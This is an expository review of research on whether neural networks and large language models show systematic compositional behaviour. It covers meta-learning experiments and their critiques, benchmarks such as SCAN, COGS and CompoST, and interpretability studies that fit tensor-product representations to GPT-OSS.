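Lake and Baroni gave the same test to people recruited online, 25 of whom passed the attention checks. These participants learned from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered ten new questions. They had seen one of the colour words in the questions only by itself. They gave the expected answer 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned. When they took its most probable answers instead, the best of ten training runs answered every question correctly.

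The people and the network also made similar kinds of errors, such as translating each word into exactly one disc. The researchers had mixed such errors into the training answers at about the rate people make them, so this resemblance is not a discovery about networks.

The method also nearly solved some of the older tests. In this case, the network practised on versions of SCAN and COGS in which the researchers had swapped the meanings of words. These are the error rates:

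| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| COGS, the 18 lexical types | 6.08% | 0.87% |

On SCAN's length test and the three COGS types with new structures, the meta-learning network failed every time.

Ordinary training also did surprisingly well on COGS. It scored 94% on 18 of the 21 types. If the types have equal weight, that comes to about 80% overall, even if it got everything wrong on the other three. Kim and Linzen's networks had reached at most 35% three years earlier, so most of the progress on COGS came from something other than meta-learning.

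Lake and Baroni write that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". Whether the network shows strong systematicity in Hadley's sense depends on what counts as its training data. Within the test episode, one colour word has appeared only on its own, so combining it with "fep" requires strong systematicity. But over the 100,000 practice episodes, the same few invented words appeared in every role, and the network practised exactly this kind of combination. Lake and Baroni acknowledge this. They conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if its questions don't resemble its solved examples. They also conclude that it doesn't extend to forms of generalisation the network hasn't practised.

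### The dispute over meta-learning

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the 14 examples and the three functions from the human experiment and generated 100 new query strings at random. For each string, they tried every assignment of the words and colours. The network solved 51 strings under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

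They looked closely at one string, which is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep" when "zup" is the colour word that the network has seen only alone. If "dax" means red and "zup" means yellow, the correct answer is three yellow discs followed by red, yellow, red. The network was right 62% of the time when "zup" meant green but only 16% of the time when it meant yellow, although the colours are interchangeable and the choice between them shouldn't matter.

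Lake suggested that the fixed order of the examples might be causing the errors. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy to 73% for green and 41% for yellow, and from 46% to 64% across all six colours. Some of the remaining errors fit another way of grouping the words, and counting those as correct raises the overall figure to 86%. The network therefore did considerably better than the first result suggests, but its accuracy still depended on the order of the examples and the choice of colour, which are irrelevant to the task.

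Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network could solve an almost identical string, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". This comparison is weaker than it looks because the correct answer is six discs of the same colour, so a network that mixed up the order would still get it right.

The researchers also tested functions unlike those in the practice episodes, which all produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn "repeat three times" from examples, but not "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". It couldn't even copy the answers to solved examples of these two rules from its input. When the researchers trained new networks without any functions that produced four discs, those networks couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times" either, though a person who understood "repeat three times" and "repeat five times" would have little trouble with it.

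Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test episodes were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 episodes with grammars that don't occur in the training data. Woydt and colleagues found that, ignoring which word had which meaning, 179 of the 200 used a combination of functions that was already in the training data.

The network did worst, with 41% accuracy, on an episode that had one word for "twice" and another for "thrice". The only example with "twice" also contained "thrice", and its answer was six discs. This implies that "twice" doubles the three discs, but the network often tripled instead. Woydt and colleagues argue that a learner should be able to check a guessed rule against the examples and correct it, while this network has to answer immediately.

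In a larger study, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, some of the same researchers (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) trained their own copy of the network and also tested the ones that Lake and Baroni had released. Their copy got 95.2% of the questions in the 200 episodes right. But its accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word inputs to 64.5% for eight-word inputs, even though both lengths were within the range it was trained on. Giving a network more examples could also lower its accuracy. A network trained with 15 examples per episode got 88% right when tested with 25 examples, but only 41% when tested with 40.

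In one experiment, Willkomm and colleagues tested two kinds of new rule. A rule's left side specifies what the function word applies to, and its right side specifies the order of the discs. When they combined a left side and a right side that the network had practised, but never together, it still got 95% right. When they changed a property that all the practised rules shared, such as the position of the function word, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45% in most cases, even though the examples demonstrated the new rule just as often. This may be why Lake and Baroni reported that their network learned some new rules, while Goodale and Mascarenhas found simple ones that it couldn't learn.

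Lake and Baroni had already said that the method doesn't extend to forms the network hasn't practised, so failures with unusual rules don't contradict them. A different result from Willkomm and colleagues is harder to reconcile with their claims. They gave the network examples of two familiar functions: f, which reverses its two arguments, and g, which keeps them in order. The examples also showed how to combine f with g, and the network reproduced every example correctly. It then failed every question that used f, g and f again.

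The network correctly answered every question that used f three times, so length was not the problem. When the researchers split the failed questions into an inner and an outer step, and supplied the correct inner result for the outer step, the network got both steps right in 98.8% of cases. Its wrong answers to the whole questions were mostly the ones it would have given if all three functions had been f. A network that Lake and Baroni had trained without human-like errors showed the same pattern, so the errors in the training data don't explain it.

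In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) make the general case for the method but don't address these failures individually. They argue that researchers have underestimated networks by testing them on skills that their training neither rewarded nor let them practise. On this view, networks failed on SCAN in 2017 more because of how they were trained than because of limits in the networks themselves. Irie and Lake concede that a network which has practised one kind of composition will probably not generalise to very different problems, and suggest that larger models may need much more varied practice.

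They also suggest that people may learn systematicity in a similar way. Preschool children seem able to combine functions they see demonstrated, while infants don't, and experience might explain the difference. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the adults in the experiment did well without any practice episodes. Both points can be true, since the adults had decades of other practice. But Irie and Lake know of no successful network that learned from anything like a child's experience, so the comparison with human development remains a proposal.

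Nobody has given people the 100 strings or the questions with f, g and f, so the critics haven't shown that the network is less systematic than people on these tasks. That comparison matters because Lake and Baroni claimed human-like systematicity, and people made errors in nearly a fifth of their answers. Still, the network scored zero on questions whose two steps it can do almost perfectly, which doesn't look like ordinary human carelessness.

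The two sides also disagree about what would meet the challenge. Lake and Baroni think it is enough to show that a standard network can acquire the behaviour. Their critics want an explanation of why a network that has the parts must also have the whole, as Fodor and Pylyshyn originally did. More practice could well correct the network's answers to the questions with f, g and f, but Willkomm and colleagues argue that the network would only have practised one more structure and would still be unable to derive it from the others.

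### Models that have read much of the web

None of these divisions works for a model that someone else trained on trillions of words. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) note in *CompoST* that companies often don't publish their training data. Even when the data are public, researchers can search them for exact copies of a test sentence but can hardly show that they contain nothing equivalent.

Hadley's levels are nearly useless for testing common words in models trained on much of the web. The training data contain "Mary" and "John" in every position a name can have, so "Mary loves John" can test weak systematicity at most. Published tests have the same problem. SCAN has been freely available online for years, so a recent model's good score may partly reflect exposure to the test during training. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity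 to models they have trained themselves.

Schmidt and colleagues get around the problem by ensuring that the model has been given all the parts of a question, rather than trying to ensure that the whole question is new to it. The model has to translate English questions into queries for DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. One training question might ask for the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama, and another for the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson. Together they contain everything needed to ask for the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson and parent of Malia Obama.

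In the easy version of the test, the training questions contain up to 75% of the relations in the largest questions, which have as many as nine. In the medium version they contain up to 50%, and in the hard version up to 25%. The score is an F1 that compares the results of the model's query with the correct ones, and 1 is perfect. These are the best results on the test questions:

| What the model received | Easy | Medium | Hard |
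|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Further training on the smaller questions | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All the relevant parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The top row is poor evidence about composition. Given a few examples, the best model on the hard version scored only 0.51 on questions with a single relation, so it often failed on the individual relations that longer questions combine. The further-trained model, a version of GPT-4o-mini, is more informative because it answered its training questions almost perfectly. Occasional errors can't explain its decline. If it got each relation right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all nine right in about 63% of cases, but it scored 0.01 on the largest questions in the hard version.

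When the prompt contains all the parts, the scores barely differ between versions. Much of the decline in the middle row may therefore come from difficulty recalling and applying what the model learned in training, not only from difficulty combining it. But even with all the parts in the prompt, the top score is 0.57, so the model still fails often.

The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these scores are better evidence about the method than about today's systems. Schmidt and colleagues add that even success on their test wouldn't prove that a model composes its answers.

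An invented vocabulary gives the tester more control. If a prompt introduces "dax" as the name of an action, the prompt contains all the model's information about that use of the word. The tester can show an invented name only as a subject and then ask about it as an object, which restores Hadley's distinction for that one word. But the words must be newly invented, because published ones may be in the training data. "Dax" and "blicket" appear in many psychology papers, and Lake and Baroni published their whole experiment.

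Goodale and Mascarenhas note that GPT-4 got 58% right on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023, compared with about 81% for people. They take this as evidence that broad training on text is not enough to produce systematic behaviour. The evidence is now old and covers one model, and a much better score from a current model would not be surprising.

Such a score would reopen the dispute over practice. Irie and Lake point out that ordinary text often introduces a new term and then uses it in new combinations a few lines later. A model that learns to predict such text gets practice much like that in Lake and Baroni's episodes, and Russin and colleagues also argue that training on large amounts of text can be seen as a kind of meta-learning. Even when a test word is invented, the model has already practised using new words in familiar constructions. To test something the model hasn't practised, the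 tester would have to invent the construction as well, and would again need to know whether the training text contained anything like it.

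## Looking for symbolic structure inside the network

If a network uses systematic representations to correctly interpret "The doctor helped the lawyer", researchers should be able to find reusable parts in its vectors, each bound to its place in the sentence. Changing the vectors to bind the part for "doctor" to a different place should then have the same effect as moving the word, even in combinations the researchers didn't use to find the parts.

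The vector swaps in BERT tested whether a network used one intermediate result, the relation between two words. A sentence has several parts, and to find them inside a network, a researcher needs a hypothesis about how one vector could hold them all without mixing them up.

### Binding words to roles

The simplest way to combine vectors is to add them. But a network that only added word vectors couldn't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3) in either order, and "chase" adds the same vector to both sentences, so the totals are identical. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

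Smolensky's tensor product representations solve it by giving each role, such as subject or object, a vector of its own. A word that occupies a role is its filler. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler vector and a role vector is the grid of numbers that results from multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r. If the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1), the two sentences come out as follows, with each grid written row by row:

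| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Word ⊗ subject | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Word ⊗ object | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The example leaves out the verb, which would add the same grid to both sums. The left-hand numbers in each sum are 4 and 3, as in plain addition. The right-hand numbers are the subject minus the object, so they change sign when the nouns swap places. One can also recover the words from the sum. For "cats chase dogs", averaging the two numbers in each row gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". Subtracting the right-hand number from the left-hand number in each row and halving the result gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs".

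The general formula for the vector of a whole structure is

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b, or W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

W is a matrix that turns the grid into a vector of the length the network uses, and b is a constant vector. W can also stretch and rotate everything, so the final numbers needn't look orderly to a person.

The formula is still restrictive. If a letter's role is its position from the left, for example, the vectors v for lists of letters must satisfy

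v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z),

because the contributions of S and the first Q cancel out. An arbitrary assignment of vectors to lists would almost certainly violate this.

### Fitting the formula to a network

Smolensky proposed the formula as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigated whether ordinary networks arrive at something like it by themselves. (Smolensky is one of the researchers.) Their method, DISCOVER, has three steps:

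1. The researchers decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. They search for the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's results as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
3. They replace the network's vectors with the formula's, let the rest of the network continue, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of up to six letters. With each letter's role defined by its position from both ends of the list, a type of recurrent network gave the right output from the formula's vectors at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten training runs. Defining roles by position from the left alone gave poor results, which makes sense because reversing a list starts from the right. Giving every letter the same role also failed.

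The number of roles doesn't explain the success. Defining a letter's role by its two neighbours gives 729 possible roles, but it worked less well than defining it by position from both ends, which gives only 21. The researchers also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the input order is irrelevant, and for those networks the version with a single role worked reasonably well. So the method can fail, and it tends to do so where one would expect.

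### What a full stop contains

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models, from GPT-2-XL, released in 2019, to newer ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3. These models have no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector for the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They then trained a separate decoder to reproduce the sentence from that vector.

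The decoder was always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet", whichever model and layer the vector came from. It was still always right when the researchers replaced that vector with the one the formula produced using only the roles of subject, verb and object.

For more complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the decoder had to write out a grammatical analysis. Surprisingly, the decoder also did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, getting 96% right instead of 71% for the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

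McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the real vectors are a noisy version of a tensor product representation and that the formula removes the noise. They may be right, but the formula has an unfair advantage. The researchers supply it with the correct words and positions for every sentence, so it restores any word that the full stop's vector has lost.

The decoder also isn't part of any of the seven models, which may make no use of what it reads.

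### Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS

In the next experiment, the researchers had GPT-OSS itself, rather than the decoder, answer questions from the formula's vectors. They used the 20-billion-parameter version and replaced its vectors in all 25 layers for every token that varied between questions. This took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so they did it for only one model.

On average, accuracy after the substitution stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. The right-hand column applies that limit to every task:

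| Domain | Task | GPT-OSS's own accuracy | Accuracy after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Solve problems such as 7 + −6 * 3 | Above 96% | At least about 94% |
| Logic | Pick the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% | At least about 74% |
| Code | Predict the output of a short Python function | Above 96% | At least about 94% |
| Language | Put a sentence into the passive | 94% | At least about 92% |
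| Language | Change the past tense to the present | Above 96% | At least about 94% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a question | Above 96% | At least about 94% |

GPT-OSS still has to do the arithmetic or rewrite the sentence. Each token it writes gets its own vector, and the researchers did not change those vectors. The experiment therefore concerns how the model represents a question. McCoy and colleagues leave open how it builds those representations and how it then uses them.

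The method also assumes a lot about roles. For each task, the researchers used their knowledge of the subject to write a program that assigns a role to every token. In arithmetic, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators came before it. To get the best results, they also had to assume that each token's vector contains all the earlier tokens, with roles that combine two positions (the code task has 3,771 such roles). In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, in the vector of the object noun".

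If GPT-OSS organises its vectors in a way that nobody thought of, this version of DISCOVER won't find it. A good fit also doesn't show that the model uses every distinction in the roles. If a network counts positions only from the left, roles that count from both ends will fit it as well as roles that count only from the left, since the formula can ignore the extra information.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

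Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can change one part of a structure and leave the others alone. To turn "The clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "The doctor helped the clever lawyer", the researcher computes

new vector = old vector − v(clever as the subject's adjective) + v(clever as the object's adjective).

The researchers made such changes in every layer and for every token whose vector should contain the word. If GPT-OSS uses these parts, it should answer as if it had received the second sentence.

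They tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 * −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. In the tense-changing task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, even though a verb in the answer may then have to change from singular to plural.

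These edits might have moved a word a few places along the sentence without regard to grammar. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian.
- The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth position to eighth, but in one it moves to the object and in the other away from it. If only position mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. For sentences of this type in the tense task, the right edit almost always worked and the wrong one almost never did. The difference was smaller with relative clauses, where the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. Position therefore seems to matter somewhat, but it can't explain the results as a whole.

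This is stronger evidence than the swaps in BERT because the formula specifies each edit beforehand, whereas Geiger and colleagues had to search for sets of examples in which every swap worked. The researchers also fitted the formula only to reproduce vectors, not to make edits that change the answer.

### Combinations left out of the fit

A formula can fit well even if the network has no reusable parts. The network might in effect store an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, the fit might include "scientist" only in roles other than subject. The formula must then predict the vector for "scientist as subject" from "scientist" in other roles and from other words as subjects. If the network's vectors for different pairs were unrelated, there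 would be no basis for this prediction.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose a list contains n missing pairs, and the formula gets all the other words right and also identifies the n remaining words. Without reusable parts, it could only put those words in a random order, which would be right with probability 1/n!, or 50% for two missing pairs and less than 1% for five.

In validation runs on full stops, with five missing pairs, the formula reached 86% to 90% for the three models checked. With two missing pairs in GPT-OSS, it reached 94% in logic and 100%, after rounding, in code and all three language tasks, but only 43% in arithmetic, below the baseline. In the final tests, the formula also clearly beat the baseline in every domain except arithmetic. These results therefore give no evidence of reusable parts in arithmetic, even though the substitution worked there.

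They also ran the procedure on two networks whose structure they had chosen. One used tensor products, and the other had an unrelated vector for each pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but it worked on missing pairs only in the tensor-product network. A network that just stores a list of unrelated vectors can therefore also get a good substitution score on familiar pairs.

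The researchers left these pairs out of their fit, but GPT-OSS's training data must have included "scientist" as a subject many times. The experiment shows that the model's vectors for familiar combinations follow a common pattern, but not that the model could extend the pattern to a word that never appeared in that role during training.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this gap and use it to explain how networks could have compositional vectors and still fail tests like COGS. Their example is word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns one vector for each word. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had been absent from the training text, it would have had no suitable vector for that word, even if the other vectors were just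 as orderly.

### Homomorphism error

If orderly vectors don't guarantee generalisation, they might still predict it. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a measure based on Montague's idea of a structure-preserving map, with hidden representations in place of meanings. They define the homomorphism error of a layer as the average of

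d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)).

Here Φ(e) is the layer's vector for the expression e, ∘ joins two expressions, and d measures distance. The symbol ⋆ stands for an operation that the researchers train to predict the vector of the whole expression from the vectors of its parts. An error of zero would mean that its predictions are always exact.

An and Du trained small transformers from scratch on commands like those in SCAN, such as "jump twice", and tested them on longer ones. To make learning harder, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands. As they inserted more of these words, the error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. In a curve fitted to these results, the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73).

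They then trained networks with a penalty on the error itself. This reduced the error and improved accuracy on the longer commands (p = 0.023, with five random starting points for each condition).

The R² is less impressive than it looks because the meaningless words affected both the error and the accuracy. Any measure that rose steadily with the number of those words would have predicted accuracy about as well. A better test would compare networks trained on equally noisy data. Changing the number of layers from one to ten doesn't help, since it had little effect on either the error or the accuracy.

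A more serious problem is that An and Du compute the vector for a whole phrase by averaging the vectors for its parts, so the vector for "jump twice" is halfway between those for "jump" and "twice". The operation ⋆ receives the vectors for both parts, so it only has to learn to average them. It could do this perfectly for any network, including an untrained one. The remaining error may depend more on how well ⋆ was trained, or how large the numbers in the vectors are, than on how the network combines words.

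The penalty may still have improved accuracy, perhaps by keeping the vectors small. To test for composition, the researchers would need to predict a vector that the network itself computes for the phrase, as McCoy and colleagues did with full stops.

### Binding vectors, function vectors and split words

Other researchers have found parts of such a system without fitting a formula to whole representations. Vegner and colleagues describe binding vectors, which Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2024. If a text says that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, a model has to represent which person lives in which country. Large enough models seem to do this by marking the members of each pair with matching vectors. This could be a mechanism for systematicity, but the experiments didn't test for systematicity, because their sentences made no sense with the subject and object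 swapped.

In the same year, Eric Todd and colleagues described function vectors, which represent a task, such as producing antonyms, rather than a thing. When researchers extract one from a model performing the task and insert it in another context, the model performs the task there too, so at least some operations are also reusable.

Vegner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aljaafari and others as evidence on the other side. It found that models spread information about words and phrases over many components and layers, rather than building them as systematic combinations of their tokens. Spreading alone isn't evidence against tensor products, which generally affect every number in a vector. McCoy and colleagues also found that changing only a word's own vector was usually enough to replace the word but not to move it, which suggests that GPT-OSS stores structure across many tokens.

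The finding about tokens is harder to dismiss, because McCoy and colleagues used only words that GPT-OSS treats as single tokens. Their experiments on that model therefore don't show how it combines the pieces of a word it has split. A model could combine pieces irregularly and still handle the resulting words systematically, much as English speakers use "turncoat" as an ordinary noun even though its parts don't give its meaning.

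### When the mapping is too flexible

To look for symbolic structure inside a network, a researcher has to choose how to translate between the network's vectors and the hypothesised parts of that structure. If the translation is flexible enough, the researcher can find almost any structure.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for causal abstraction, the theory behind swaps like those in BERT. A researcher matches each variable of a proposed algorithm to part of the network, and the match is good if corresponding changes to the two always lead the algorithm and the network to the same output.

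In recent work, the matching part is seldom a whole vector. The researcher recodes the vector with a reversible function φ, replaces some entries of the result with the corresponding entries from another input, reverses φ, and runs the rest of the network. A computer can search for the φ with which the most swaps produce the output the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually restrict φ to linear functions, such as rotations.

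Sutter and colleagues show that without such a limit, for any algorithm and any network that perform the same task, some φ will match one to the other. They assume that different inputs lead to different vectors, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough layers and entries to fit the algorithm's steps. They also assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do. Roughly, a vector that identifies the whole input contains everything any algorithm could need. An unrestricted φ can then recode the vectors so that each swap produces a vector that gives the required output. In that case φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

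They also tested this on a task in which a language model has to continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible φ, the swaps worked 100% of the time even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

The proof shows only that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on other examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their φ on names that weren't in its training data, it mostly failed. They conclude that success on new material should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis.

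A linear φ was also more informative, because it worked almost perfectly only in the fully trained model and its success during training roughly followed the model's own. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to assume that networks store everything linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some reassurance by reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can do so.

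*Parasite Features* (2026) describes how even linear maps can mislead a researcher by connecting causally unrelated features and so imitating the variable the researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a type of linear map more flexible than a plain rotation made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to such errors, but on harder tasks they failed to find meaningful representations at all.

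DISCOVER is less exposed to these problems than a method that trains φ on the swaps. Its formula has to reproduce the network's vectors, it fails with unsuitable roles, and in most domains it succeeds on pairs that were not used in the fit. But it uses an unrestricted linear map, W. A useful control for the full-stop results would be to fit the formula to an untrained copy of each model and train a new decoder to read its vectors.

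Finding a description that fits the network wouldn't show that it's the only one, either. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Maxime Méloux and others that matched many different algorithms to the same network. Tensor products also have alternatives, including holographic reduced representations, which combine fillers and roles into shorter vectors. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major alternatives are special cases of their formula, so a good fit can't distinguish between them.

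This ambiguity mostly doesn't matter for systematicity, because all these schemes bind reusable fillers to reusable roles. An alternative scheme without reusable parts would matter much more, and the results on missing pairs are the main evidence against such a scheme.

### Would this satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn?

According to Vegner and colleagues, anyone who claims to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn must show whether a network has systematic representations. The experiments on GPT-OSS come closer to showing this than any test of a model's answers could. But if the experiments succeed, Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that the network is systematic because it implements a symbol system.

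McCoy and colleagues don't accept that description. They favour limitivism, their name for Smolensky's 1988 view that networks come close to being symbol systems but never quite are. One of their reasons is that edits to GPT-OSS's vectors worked only about 90% of the time.

But the edits might have failed because GPT-OSS uses slightly different roles from the ones the researchers wrote down, in which case the model could still be perfectly symbolic. Fodor and Pylyshyn also never expected an implementation to be free of errors, since people make mistakes too. The case for limitivism would be stronger if the deviations followed a pattern that helped the model do something a symbol system can't. McCoy and colleagues think this is likely, for instance where language mixes rules with statistical tendencies, but they leave it to future work.

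Fodor also objected to tensor products in particular. In 1990 he and Brian McLaughlin argued that the parts of such a vector aren't present in it the way the word "John" is present in a written sentence, and so can't cause anything. The edits make this harder to maintain. Subtracting the vector for "clever as the subject's adjective" and adding the one for "clever as the object's adjective" changes what GPT-OSS writes, as changing a real constituent should. A critic could still insist that the researchers' formula separates the part from the rest of the vector and that nothing in the network does. To answer that, someone would have to show how later layers extract a filler from its role.

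Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation of why a mind that can represent "John loves Mary" must also be able to represent "Mary loves John" applies to a network once it has vectors for John, Mary and the roles, and a general way of binding them. But nothing in a transformer's design requires it to develop these vectors or a way of binding them. As far as the evidence goes, GPT-OSS developed them by training on text from people who were already systematic. In the experiments with letters, similar structure appeared in four quite different types of network, so training may tend to produce it whenever a task depends on order. A tendency still falls short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, which was a mechanism that makes systematicity the default.

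The tasks also favour a symbolic account because, as McCoy and colleagues note, a programmer could write a simple symbolic program that solves every one of them perfectly. Khandelwal and Pavlick found both compositional and direct routes on tasks that included recalling facts. A model might therefore nearly implement a symbol system when it puts a sentence into the passive, but work quite differently when it recalls a director's year of birth.
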